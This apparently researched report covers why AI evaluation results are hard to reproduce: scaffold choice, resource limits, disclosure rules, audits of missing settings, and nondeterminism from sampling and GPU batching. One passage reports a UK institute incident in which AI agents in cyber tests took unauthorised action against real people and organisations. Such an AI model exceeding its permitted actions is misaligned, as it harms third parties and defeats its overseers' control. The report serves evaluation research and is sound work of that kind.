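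Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses Anthropic's method to set resources and gives every task an eight-hour time limit, which the best models rarely reach. Shorter limits can hide successes. In Arjmandi's experiment, 22 of the 81 runs that timed out had already produced a working solution. Even version 4.0 doesn't treat all models equally, because Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of output tokens and the maintainers hadn't turned on a setting that would have allowed it more.

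Users can now tell from Terminal-Bench's version number what to do with old results. If the first number changes, the tasks or the agent's environment have changed and users have to rerun the test. If the second changes, they only need to rescore the stored outputs, and if the third changes, old scores remain valid. Other tests could usefully copy this system, because it lets outsiders see which published scores are still comparable without reading the code.

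Internet access can distort a score much more than memory. The Shandong researchers audited 439 early runs with web access and found that the agent had retrieved the original human-written repair from GitHub in 312 of them (71%). They discarded the runs and blocked network access. Two models may get very different scores on SWE-bench Verified if only one has internet access, and the higher score could mostly reflect skill at searching.

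The UK institute now faces a related problem with its cybersecurity results. It had given agents open internet access as standard in its cyber testing, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs of an evaluation. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that by 1 October it had tightened its internet controls and could resume most of its evaluations.

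Scores from before and after this change may not be comparable. An agent that can no longer download a tool or look up a technique might solve fewer challenges, so a new model could score below an old one without being less capable. Other changes could raise scores. In some earlier runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, and the institute is adding checks to prevent this. The incident report doesn't estimate the size of either effect. The best solution would be to rerun a few older models under the new controls while they are still available, much as METR did when it changed platforms. The problem is probably limited to cyber testing, because the institute says its other evaluations already had fine-grained controls.

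### One scaffold for every model, or the best for each?

Testers disagree about what to hold fixed when they compare agents. Some run every model in the same scaffold, and others give each model the scaffold that suits it best.

The main argument for using the same scaffold for every model is that any difference in scores then comes from the models, or at least from how they respond to identical conditions. It also leaves testers less room to manipulate the result. Epoch warns that customising the setup for each model risks "hill-climbing", or adjusting it until the score goes up. If a company tried 20 scaffolds on its own model and one on a rival's, the comparison would partly measure the effort spent on each. Epoch considers a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent usually good enough for comparing models. Such a scaffold is also easier to reproduce, since an outsider can read all 100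 lines of code and save a copy.

However, using the same scaffold for every model isn't necessarily fair. A tester who used Goose for everything would conclude that Qwen3.8-27B is very poor at office work, while one who used OpenCode would rank it above Gemma-4-31B, another small model. METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and its published comparison used those pairings. Using one scaffold for both would probably have put one of them at a disadvantage.

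Tailored scaffolds make more sense for measuring what a model can do at its best. A government institute that wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack should assume that a determined attacker will look for a good scaffold. An underestimate would be dangerous, and a fair ranking of the models hardly matters. Tailored scaffolds are also useful to people choosing a product, who want to know how it performs as sold. For a coding model, that usually means inside the company's own software.

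Leaderboards that tailor scaffolds to models often do so for only some of the models. Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks, lists Anthropic's models in Claude Code, OpenAI's in Codex and Grok 4.6 in Grok Build, but it runs the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 in Claude Code, a competitor's product. In Harness-Bench, Claude Code was the worst of the seven scaffolds for Kimi K3, 9.5 points behind the best. Harness-Bench uses different tasks, so those points can't be added to Kimi K3's score of 7.1% on Terminal-Bench-Science, but the scaffold may partly explain the model's position on that leaderboard.

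Testers can guard against hill-climbing by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another. When Yao and colleagues did this, picking a separate scaffold for each model instead of the best shared one changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points, but raised the share of perfectly completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points. Tailoring may therefore matter less than either side assumes, provided that the shared scaffold is good, although ARC-AGI-3 is a counterexample.

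The two Astra models show why both kinds of score are worth reporting. Between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, the score with OpenAI's adapter rose only from 99.9% to 100%, because there was almost no room left to improve, while the score in the Standard harness rose by 7.6 points. Someone who saw only the adapted scores would have missed this difference between the versions, but the standard scores alone would have given the impression that the test remained difficult for OpenAI's models.

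Running every task in two scaffolds is expensive, but a tester could run the full test in a common scaffold and a random sample of it in each model's best one. If the two scores agree on the shared tasks, there is little reason to run the rest twice. Golev argues that testers should also publish the full specification of the scaffold, the tokens used and the time taken. These details would help an outsider most when two scores disagree. An outsider checking a developer's score has to use the developer's scaffold and resource limits, because a different score in a standard scaffold wouldn't show that the developer had reported anything wrong.

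## What must a developer disclose for a result to be rerun, and how much is disclosed?

To rerun a developer's test, an outsider needs the same model, test items, code and settings. Public records of evaluation results usually lack even basic settings, and most official guidance on disclosure is voluntary. The European Union comes closest to requiring reproducible evaluations, but it lets developers share the details privately with a regulator.

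### What an outsider needs

Suppose again that a developer reports that its new model solves 60% of a set of capture-the-flag challenges. An outsider who wants to rerun the test needs to know everything in the left column:

| What the developer must disclose | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and provider | The outsider tests an updated model, or a copy that the provider has compressed to save money |
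| Whether safeguards were on | Refusals look like a lack of ability |
| System message and task prompts | The model misunderstands the task or answers in a format the scorer can't read |
| Scaffold code and its version | The agent handles errors and interruptions differently |
| Tools and internet access | The agent lacks software it needs, or finds the answer online |
| Limits on tokens, messages, time and memory | The agent stops before it has finished |
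| Temperature and other sampling settings | The answers vary more, or less, than in the original |
| Reasoning effort | The model thinks for less time and scores lower |
| Dataset version and split | The outsider uses different questions |
| Scoring code | Right answers in an unexpected format count as wrong |
| Grader model and its prompt | A stricter grader lowers the score |
| Number of runs and the rule for combining them | The best of five attempts passes for a single attempt |
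| Logs | Nobody can tell which of the other items caused a mismatch |

(A split is a part of a dataset with its own purpose, such as tuning prompts or producing the final score.)

A multiple-choice test needs fewer of these, because it has no scaffold, tools or grader. An agentic test can need all of them.

Safeguards can make a rerun impossible even after full disclosure. Public models refuse many dangerous requests, so a developer may measure dangerous capabilities on an internal version that refuses less. If that version solves 60% of the challenges and the public model refuses half of them, an outsider using the public model can score at most 50%, whatever the settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to document whether safeguards were on and describe any attempts to get around them.

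The dataset version matters even when the questions stay the same, because the right answers can change. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada gives the example of a general knowledge test that asks who the current prime minister of Canada is. After an election, an old answer key could mark a correct reply wrong.

A rerun also can't show how the developer chose its settings. If the developer tried 30 prompts on all 200 challenges and reported the best score, an outsider who used that prompt would get the same inflated number. The network therefore advises evaluators to record the settings they tried and rejected, and to divide the test items into three groups. As a rule of thumb, they use a handful of items to explore, 70–80% to tune the settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. With 200 challenges, the final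 score would be based on only 40 to 60 of them, so it would be less precise but also less likely to be inflated by tuning.

A developer that uses Inspect already has most of this information in its logs. Disclosing it would take little work beyond pinning the dataset and sandbox, releasing the code and removing anything sensitive.

### What official guidance asks for

The network's July 2026 guide covers most of the items in the table. It recommends that evaluators record the model version, provider, commit identifier and all relevant settings, and keep full logs of both the tested model and any grader. It also recommends frameworks such as Inspect and Moonshot, because they reduce coding errors and make results easier for others to replicate.

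The network wrote the guide for third-party evaluators, not for developers. It advises them to keep their logs, which is different from publishing them. The guide doesn't cover agentic tests, although many of its recommendations also apply to them.

NIST AI 800-2, the US draft guidelines on automated tests, has a wider audience that includes developers. NIST released the draft in January 2026, accepted comments until 31 March, and doesn't seem to have finished it. The network's guide still linked to the draft in July, and NIST's recent announcements include newer drafts but no final version of this one. Even a final version would be voluntary to adopt.

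Canada advises all evaluators to disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The Canadian department also recommends disclosing the grader's version and prompt, and it proposes transparency as the default. Developers who followed these recommendations would disclose enough for many reruns, but the recommendations are voluntary.

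According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the governments in the network agreed that evaluations should be transparent and "in principle, repeatable". They left open what evaluators should share, what they should keep secret, and how flexible a standard report template should be.

### The European duty

Unlike these guides, the EU's AI Act is binding law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that Article 55(1) requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them to identify and reduce systemic risks. These are large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks.

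Independent experts wrote a code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but regulators presume that a developer that follows the code is complying with the law. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers evaluations of systemic risk. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek aren't on the list. If the Act's rules on systemic risk apply to their models, they have to show compliance some other way.

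The rules took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them at first. The Commission explained in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) that enforcement would start one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. The first date, 2 August 2026, has passed. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code.

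In Appendix 3.1 of its safety and security chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits signatories to reproducible evaluations. The appendix defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results with the same data, techniques, code and conditions, so that other researchers can check them. This is close to what an outsider does in a rerun.

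A developer can show that an evaluation is reproducible by pointing to a successful reproduction by an independent group, by securely giving the EU's AI Office enough data, code and documentation, or by citing its use of public interfaces, technical standards and tools. The last option seems too lenient if it is enough on its own. A developer could run a test in Inspect, keep the prompt and scaffold secret, and still claim to have used a public tool, even though no outsider could rerun the test.

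Under the code, regulators get much more information than the public. By the time a model goes on the market, the AI Office should normally receive a full report on its risks, redacted only where national security law requires it. The developer must also keep a detailed description of its evaluations for at least ten years and provide it on request. The public gets a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the results, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer can remove sensitive commercial information from this summary.

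Even the AI Office may not have enough information to rerun a test. If it had only a detailed description, it would have to reimplement the test, so asking for the code and logs too would put it in a much better position to rerun it.

The code also gives developers a reason to care about small differences between harnesses. A signatory can skip some duties, including outside evaluation, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores at most negligibly higher than the old one on relevant tests. A more capable model could meet this condition if it were tested with a weak scaffold. The code requires rigorous tests and a wide safety margin to prevent this, but a regulator would need to see both harnesses to be sure.

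### How much of this reaches the public

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined how much information accompanies public test results. It collected 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 tests. Some came from frameworks such as Inspect and HELM, through software that converts their output to a common format. Others came from leaderboards or volunteers.

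The researchers then matched different names for the same model or test, and checked each record for a few settings. Every record needed the temperature and the maximum length of a reply. Records of agentic tests also needed the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. These were the main results:

| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| At least one required setting was missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, test and metric |
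| Maximum reply length was missing | 95.6% | The same combinations |
| Temperature was missing | 93.9% | The same combinations |
| Evaluation plan and limits were missing | 100% | The agentic tests among them |
| Basic settings present in developers' records | 0.0% | 180 pairs of model and test with results from both sides |
| Basic settings present in third parties' records | 16.6% | The same 180 pairs |
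| Only one party had reported a result | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and test |
| Scores differed by more than a 5% threshold | 51.9% | 181 groups of results from several organisations |

The comparison of 180 pairs is especially useful because it covers developers and third parties on the same models and tests. Third parties disclosed little, and the audit found no disclosures from developers.

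The developers may still have published some of these settings, because the audit marks a setting as missing whenever it isn't in the database record. If a developer gave the temperature in a footnote and the database copied only the score, it would count as missing. Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps are properties of the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That is probably true, but someone who read every system card by hand might well find more than 0.0%. Third parties may also have scored better partly because more of them use frameworks whose output is easy to convert.

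The audit is lenient about what a record must contain. A question-and-answer result needs only the temperature and the maximum reply length on record to pass. It can pass without a random seed, hardware details or the prompt. So the 3.5% of combinations that passed aren't necessarily reproducible.

Developers were the only source for 15.1% of the results on agentic tests, 12.5% on general tests and 0.8% on safety tests. Most of the single-source results behind the 98.2% figure therefore seem to come from third parties. The developer-only share is highest for agentic tests, which is a concern because the harness can change those scores the most.

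The 51.9% figure covers only the 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same metric. About 900 pairs of model and test had results from more than one party, and only 7.2% of these showed a difference above the threshold, but many of them probably had no metric in common to compare. The threshold is also the same for every test and does not account for chance, so differences on short tests will exceed it more often than differences on long ones. Epoch AI's comparison of eight developers' scores on GPQA Diamond found much closer agreement.

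The audit also scored each test's documentation against a list of 28 items, such as its purpose and known limitations. The median test documented about three of them (10.7%). This score is partly unfair to the tests' authors, since at least one item (whether a test is still in active use) relies on voluntary disclosure to the Evaluation Cards project. But authors could have documented many of the other items without any new platform.

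### What a system card leaves out

System cards give more context than a leaderboard but can still leave large gaps. Anthropic's description of its internal cybersecurity suite for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 identifies the models, one of the tests (ExploitBench) and the organisation that ran that test. Of the items listed above, it omits the scaffold, the limits and the version of ExploitBench. An outsider would have to find these elsewhere or ask Anthropic.

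Some cards describe how developers adjusted a test to bring out a model's abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared disclosures about eight developers' models with the EU code's rules on elicitation. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it noted that the cybersecurity tests used flexible token limits and that some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks included results with five attempts per task.

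Those details help a reader judge whether the developer made a serious effort at elicitation, but a rerun requires more precision. "Flexible" limits could mean that the agent got 2 million tokens on one challenge and 20 million on another, and an outsider would need both numbers to repeat the test.

### Reasons to keep things secret

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some items on the list. Tests of dangerous knowledge may contain detailed questions and answers about making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. The Canadian department advises evaluators not to publish such material. It suggests explaining how they created and validated the dataset instead, and perhaps adding some harmless artificial examples.

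Attack methods raise a similar problem. Publishing the exact prompt that defeats a model's safeguards would let other researchers repeat the test, but it would also let anyone misuse the model. Logs are a particular concern because a single file can contain the dangerous question, the successful attack and the model's harmful answer.

Publishing test items can also ruin a harmless test, because they may end up in a later model's training data. Authors can put a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text, in the files so that developers can recognise and exclude them. This doesn't always work, and a developer could use the published items to generate similar questions for training. Canada concludes that authors have to withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce the risk substantially.

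Developers also have commercial reasons to keep some details secret. A scaffold may contain months of engineering work that a competitor could copy, and a system message may reveal how a product works. The case for secrecy is much weaker for settings such as temperature, which customers can often choose themselves.

These reasons don't justify the gaps in the audit. Disclosing the maximum reply length or the number of runs wouldn't help anyone build a weapon or help a model cheat on the test. Developers could keep the test items secret and still publish the model version, limits, sampling settings, reasoning effort and number of runs. An outsider couldn't rerun the test with these details alone, but could see whether two published scores came from similar conditions.

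### Checking results in private

Different audiences can receive different amounts of detail. The Canadian post distinguishes between trusted bodies such as government institutes, the developers of the tested model, and the public. For the capture-the-flag test, the developer could publish its settings and a description of the challenges, and give an institute the challenges themselves, the scaffold and the logs. The institute could then rerun the test and publish its own score.

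Governments have begun to make the necessary agreements with developers. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for tests before release. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to NIST's page on the center, its duties include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks.

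Such agreements help the public only if the institute reports what it did. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but hadn't released the document or the metrics, or said when companies would start using it. If the government announces that a model passed under this framework, outsiders won't know whether anyone reran the developer's tests or ran different ones. An institute could fix this without revealing secrets by stating which of the developer's tests it reran, whose code it used and how much its scores differed from the developer's.

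The EU code also relies on independent evaluators, who should get adequate information, computing power and time. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Where appropriate, evaluators should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which would solve the problem of public models refusing to answer. The developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' tests without permission, so evaluators can use secret questions with less risk that the questions will end up in training data.

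A developer is exempt from using an outside evaluator if its model counts as similarly safe or safer, or if the developer searches early and can't find a qualified one. The code also doesn't specifically require the evaluator to repeat the developer's own tests. An evaluator could spend all 20 days on new tests and corroborate the developer's conclusions without checking the published scores.

Secret test sets are another way to corroborate a result. An institute could hold back 100 capture-the-flag challenges and compare a model's score on them with its score on the public ones. If the model solves 60% of the public challenges but only 35% of equally difficult secret ones, it may have trained on the public set. NIST has started a similar program, the AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models on exclusive data, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).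 The program will begin with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

When an organisation keeps its test data secret, nobody else can rerun its results. If NIST reports a score on data that only it has, for example, other people have to trust its harness. NIST could reduce the need for trust by releasing its code and settings, and by publishing questions it no longer needs.

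### Running the test where the secrets are

An evaluator can also run the developer's package on the developer's premises. The scaffold and the unreleased model would stay on the company's computers, and the evaluator could check the settings and watch the results come in. This is probably the simplest way to rerun a test with a commercially sensitive scaffold. But the developer controls the machines, so the evaluator has to verify that the model and code are the ones that produced the published score.

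If the evaluator also has material to keep secret, the two sides can use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer's hardware that hides the data and software inside it from the machine's operator. The developer puts in the model and the evaluator puts in the questions. Neither can read the other's material, and only the agreed results come out.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for this purpose, tried the method in a small pilot with staff from the UK institute and Anthropic. Anthropic supplied an open-source model as a stand-in for its own, and the UK institute hosted a set of biology questions, according to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The test ran in a secure enclave on NVIDIA H100 chips.

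The pilot showed that the parts could work together, but no secret Anthropic model was at risk. OpenMined later went further by evaluating a proprietary model, as it reported in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to work with OpenMined on tests that keep the model, data or questions confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

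This approach will probably work for question sets before it works for agents. An agentic test needs a sandbox and tools as well as the model, and all of these would have to run inside the protected system or connect to it safely. Bugs would also be harder to find, because evaluators usually find them by reading the logs, which one side may not be allowed to see.

### How a common format helps

Every Eval Ever, a project by Batzner and colleagues, collects results from many frameworks and has a standard format for describing a run. The format has fields for the temperature, maximum reply length, prompt template and reasoning settings, and for whether the developer, a third party or both together ran the test. Reuel and colleagues used the project as their source of data about test runs.

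The format can hold both overall scores and results for individual test items, so a developer could publish the overall record and give the item-level results only to an institute. For the capture-the-flag test, the public would see the 60% score, the model, the settings and the limits. The institute would also see which challenges the model solved. The public could check that the institute's published record had the same settings as the developer's, because both would use the same names for the same things.

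A standard format also lets software look for differences. Suppose the institute gets 52% instead of 60%. If both sides have filled in the fields, a program can list the settings that differ, and the institute can investigate those first. The Evaluation Cards website already does something similar for public results. One of its sample warnings reads, "Scores diverge by 0.07 across different setups: Temperature, Shot Count". (The shot count is the number of worked examples in the prompt.)

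Because a test's name can be ambiguous, Evaluation Cards also gives each score a full path. For example, the path for a claimed GPT-5 score of 0.994 on MATH identifies the version (MATH-500), the category (advanced math) and the metric (accuracy).

Developers could use the format without giving up their internal software by writing a converter. They would need to test the converter carefully, because a mislabelled setting could mislead an outsider more than a blank one.

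The format can't make anyone fill in the fields. Evaluation Cards shows what is missing but deliberately doesn't grade developers or set a minimum standard. Regulators and large customers have more influence over what developers disclose. The AI Office, for instance, could ask signatories to submit a complete record for each evaluation along with the code, which would make missing settings obvious before the model had been on the market long.

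## Why does the same model answer the same prompt differently?

An outsider who has the developer's model, code and settings will still get some different answers, because software usually picks a model's words partly at random. Setting the temperature to zero removes that deliberate randomness, but rounding in the server's arithmetic can still change a word and then everything after it. Both cause nondeterminism, meaning that the output varies even when the input and settings stay the same. A provider may also have changed the model or how it runs. That is a separate problem, because averaging over more runs reduces random variation but doesn't remove the effect of such a change.

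### Sampling and temperature

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score. The software turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

p_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the raw score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the tokens that could come next. A low temperature stretches the gaps between the scores, so the leading token gets more of the probability. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, A, B and C, with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0:

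| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

At a temperature of exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and takes the token with the highest score.

Evaluators can't always set the temperature to zero. The experiments in *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) used zero for Anthropic's models, but OpenAI's GPT-5 models didn't support that setting and ran at 1. Gemini 3 Pro also ran at 1, because Google recommends it.

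Setting the temperature to zero can also change a model's score. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 60% on every question would score about 60% at a temperature of 1 and 100% at zero. Evan Miller, who has written on the statistics of evaluations, warns that lowering the temperature can bias a score in this way (cited in *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026). For agents, lowering the temperature can reduce the score instead. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, an open-weight coding model, solved 31.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. The temperature made no clear difference for another model, Devstral-2.

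A high temperature can make an agent fail every task. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 100 software bugs. The model fixed 34% of them at a temperature of 1 and none at 1.5, because it wrote commands that the harness couldn't read. With a sampling rule called min-p, which here dropped every token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one, it fixed 50% at 1.5. The choice of rule made little difference at a temperature of 1. Anyone rerunning a test at a high temperature therefore needs to know the sampling rule as well as the temperature.

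### Why temperature zero doesn't end the variation

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits:

(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000 + 4 = 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1000 + 8 = 1010

In the first sum, 1004 rounds down to 1000 twice and both fours disappear. In the second, the fours combine first, and 1008 rounds up to 1010. Many real models run at close to this precision, in a 16-bit format called BF16 that keeps between two and three significant digits. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven.

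Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order of addition would change from one run to the next. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, argues that a common explanation is mostly wrong. That explanation was that a GPU, the type of chip that runs most models, does many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. But a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time.

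The AI company traced the variation to batching. A server saves time by processing several users' requests together, and it splits up the sums in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. The order of additions for the same prompt may therefore differ depending on whether it shares a batch with three others or with 30. The user can't see how busy the server is, so the result looks random.

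The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answered the same question twice at temperature zero on different computing setups. In the first run, it gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it wrote "know". In the second, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so it wrote "have". Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so after that word the model was continuing a slightly different text in each run.

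Long answers have more chances to split. If each token has a probability p of flipping, the chance that an answer of L tokens differs somewhere is:

1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of flipping, the chance of at least one flip is about 10% for an answer of 100 tokens, 63% for 1,000 tokens and over 99.99% for 10,000. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used this formula in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* to predict how often answers would differ between GPUs, and their predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rates. Reasoning models write such long answers that two runs of the same prompt should almost never match exactly.

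### Measuring the noise

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models, now long out of date, ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature zero. On some tasks, a model's best and worst runs differed by up to 15%. On college mathematics questions, GPT-4o never used identical wording in all ten runs, and it chose the same answer all ten times for only half of the questions. Llama-3-8B gave identical results when the researchers ran it on their own GPUs without the usual techniques for speeding up a server. They guessed correctly that those techniques caused part of the variation.

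Thinking Machines Lab then tested its explanation. It gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 answers included 80 distinct versions, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

The company next replaced the model's main calculations with batch-invariant versions, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. This is strong evidence that batching caused the variation, since the model, the prompt and the temperature hadn't changed.

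The fix makes the server slower, because it can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, soon cut the average slowdown to about 34%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). They also made random sampling repeatable, so the same input and seed produce the same tokens even at a temperature above zero.

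Batch-invariant code can still give different answers on different chips. Cooper and colleagues ran three small models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with the same software and a temperature of zero. Depending on the model and the test, between 31% and 100% of problems got different answers on at least two of the chips. The researchers then wrote software that does the additions in most of the model's calculations in the same order on any chip. The differences disappeared in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, and only one problem still differed in the twelfth. But those calculations can't use the GPU's fastest arithmetic units.

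In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) examined the probabilities that models assign to words. They ran four small models on three NVIDIA chips and one Huawei chip, in batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16 prompts, repeating each setup 50 times. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 barely changed. The pattern was almost the same for every model and chip.

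Under the softmax formula, if rounding raises one token's score by 0.1 relative to its only rival, a probability of 50% becomes 52.5%, but 99% becomes only 99.1%. A model that gives high probability to most of the tokens it chooses will therefore be more repeatable than one that gives them lower probability, even if the rounding differences are equally large in both.

Fu and colleagues conclude that rounding also has a substantial effect at temperatures above zero. It does change the wording of answers substantially, but it probably matters less for scores. When the software is already choosing at random between two tokens at 50% each, small changes in those odds between runs add little randomness.

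It isn't clear what batch size an evaluator should use. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. The two groups used different setups (Yuan and colleagues split each model across two or four GPUs), so the best size may depend on the hardware.

### From different words to different scores

Many changes in an answer's wording don't affect the score, and those that do partly cancel out. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked several models the same general knowledge questions ten times. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama-3-8B-instruct gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on only 79% of the questions. Yet its accuracy averaged 64.5%, and runs typically differed from that average by only 0.2 percentage points (the standard deviation). Questions that switched from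 wrong to right tended to offset those that switched from right to wrong.

This works less well for short tests with long answers. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, at temperature zero in 12 setups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, its score had a standard deviation of about nine points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and one point on a set of 500 easier problems. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers can move the score a lot.

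In FP32, the standard deviation on AIME'24 fell to zero. But FP32 doubles the memory and time a model needs, so few providers would use it for ordinary customers.

### Why agents vary more

If an agent words a command differently, the computer may return a different result, which the agent reads before deciding what to do next. The tools can also add variation of their own, for example when a program takes longer than usual to run.

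In an example from Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a library for building websites. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to "search for the Paginator class" and the other with a plan to "check the Django source code". The first agent looked only in the file where it expected to find the code and put its change in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

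Single runs in this study varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points over ten runs of all 500 tasks with each combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures. At temperature zero, the standard deviations ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points and were never lower than at the model's usual temperature. Runs did stay identical for longer at zero. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold, the typical pair of runs split at the 56th token, compared with the 5th at a temperature of 1, but that delay hardly helps in a record of many thousands of tokens.

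Results on individual tasks are much less predictable than the total score. DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per attempt in its better scaffold. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of them at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. An outsider who reruns one task from a developer's log could easily see a failure where the developer saw a success, even though neither made a mistake.

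Bjarnason and colleagues expect variation to grow as tasks get longer, which is plausible, but they did not measure it. The models they tested are also weak by current standards. A stronger model that solves most tasks every time would have less room to vary, so it is hard to say how large the effect is for the best agents today.

### When the thing tested has changed

Two companies can serve the same open-weight model and get different scores. Epoch AI tested several such models on the GPQA Diamond science questions through many providers, and found differences for every model. It considers the choice of provider the largest source of variation in results for open-weight models. Some of the faults were easy to miss:

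- Several providers cut replies short, in some cases because their real length limit was lower than the one they advertised.
- Some had limits that were too low for the test. The model gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for some of these questions.
- One provider didn't receive the reasoning effort setting from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to providers. The model scored the same at low, medium and high effort.
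- Providers served the then-new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3.

If a request still failed after three retries, Epoch counted it as a wrong answer, which it doesn't normally do in its published results. The gaps therefore partly reflect how reliable the providers were, and an evaluator who kept retrying would have seen smaller ones. Retrying doesn't help with a shortened reply that arrives without an error message, because the reply looks like a bad answer from the model.

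Evaluators can use the model developer's own service as a reference, but Epoch warns that these services often have weaker data security guarantees than other providers, so evaluators with secret questions may not want to send them there.

The prompt can change without anyone editing it. Before a model reads a conversation, the software wraps it in a template, and the template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When Cooper and colleagues' runs continued past midnight, the date in the prompt changed, which made up to 37.6% of the answers differ between chips that would otherwise have agreed. The researchers could have mistaken this for a hardware effect, so they fixed the date for all the results they reported.

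A provider can also put a new model behind an old name, as DeepSeek did with `deepseek-v4-flash`, or withdraw a model, so nobody outside the company can rerun it.

Nondeterminism makes silent updates harder to detect. If an unchanged model can give 80 different answers to the same prompt, a new answer isn't evidence of an update. An evaluator can ask the model the same set of questions every week and track the average score. Movement between 78% and 82% is probably noise, but a lasting drop to 70% probably reflects a change. Epoch mentions more precise methods for detecting compressed or faulty copies, but they require a correct local copy of the model, knowledge of the provider's software, and settings that not all providers offer.

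### What the evaluator and the provider can control

A framework such as Inspect can help with only some of these problems when a company hosts the model:

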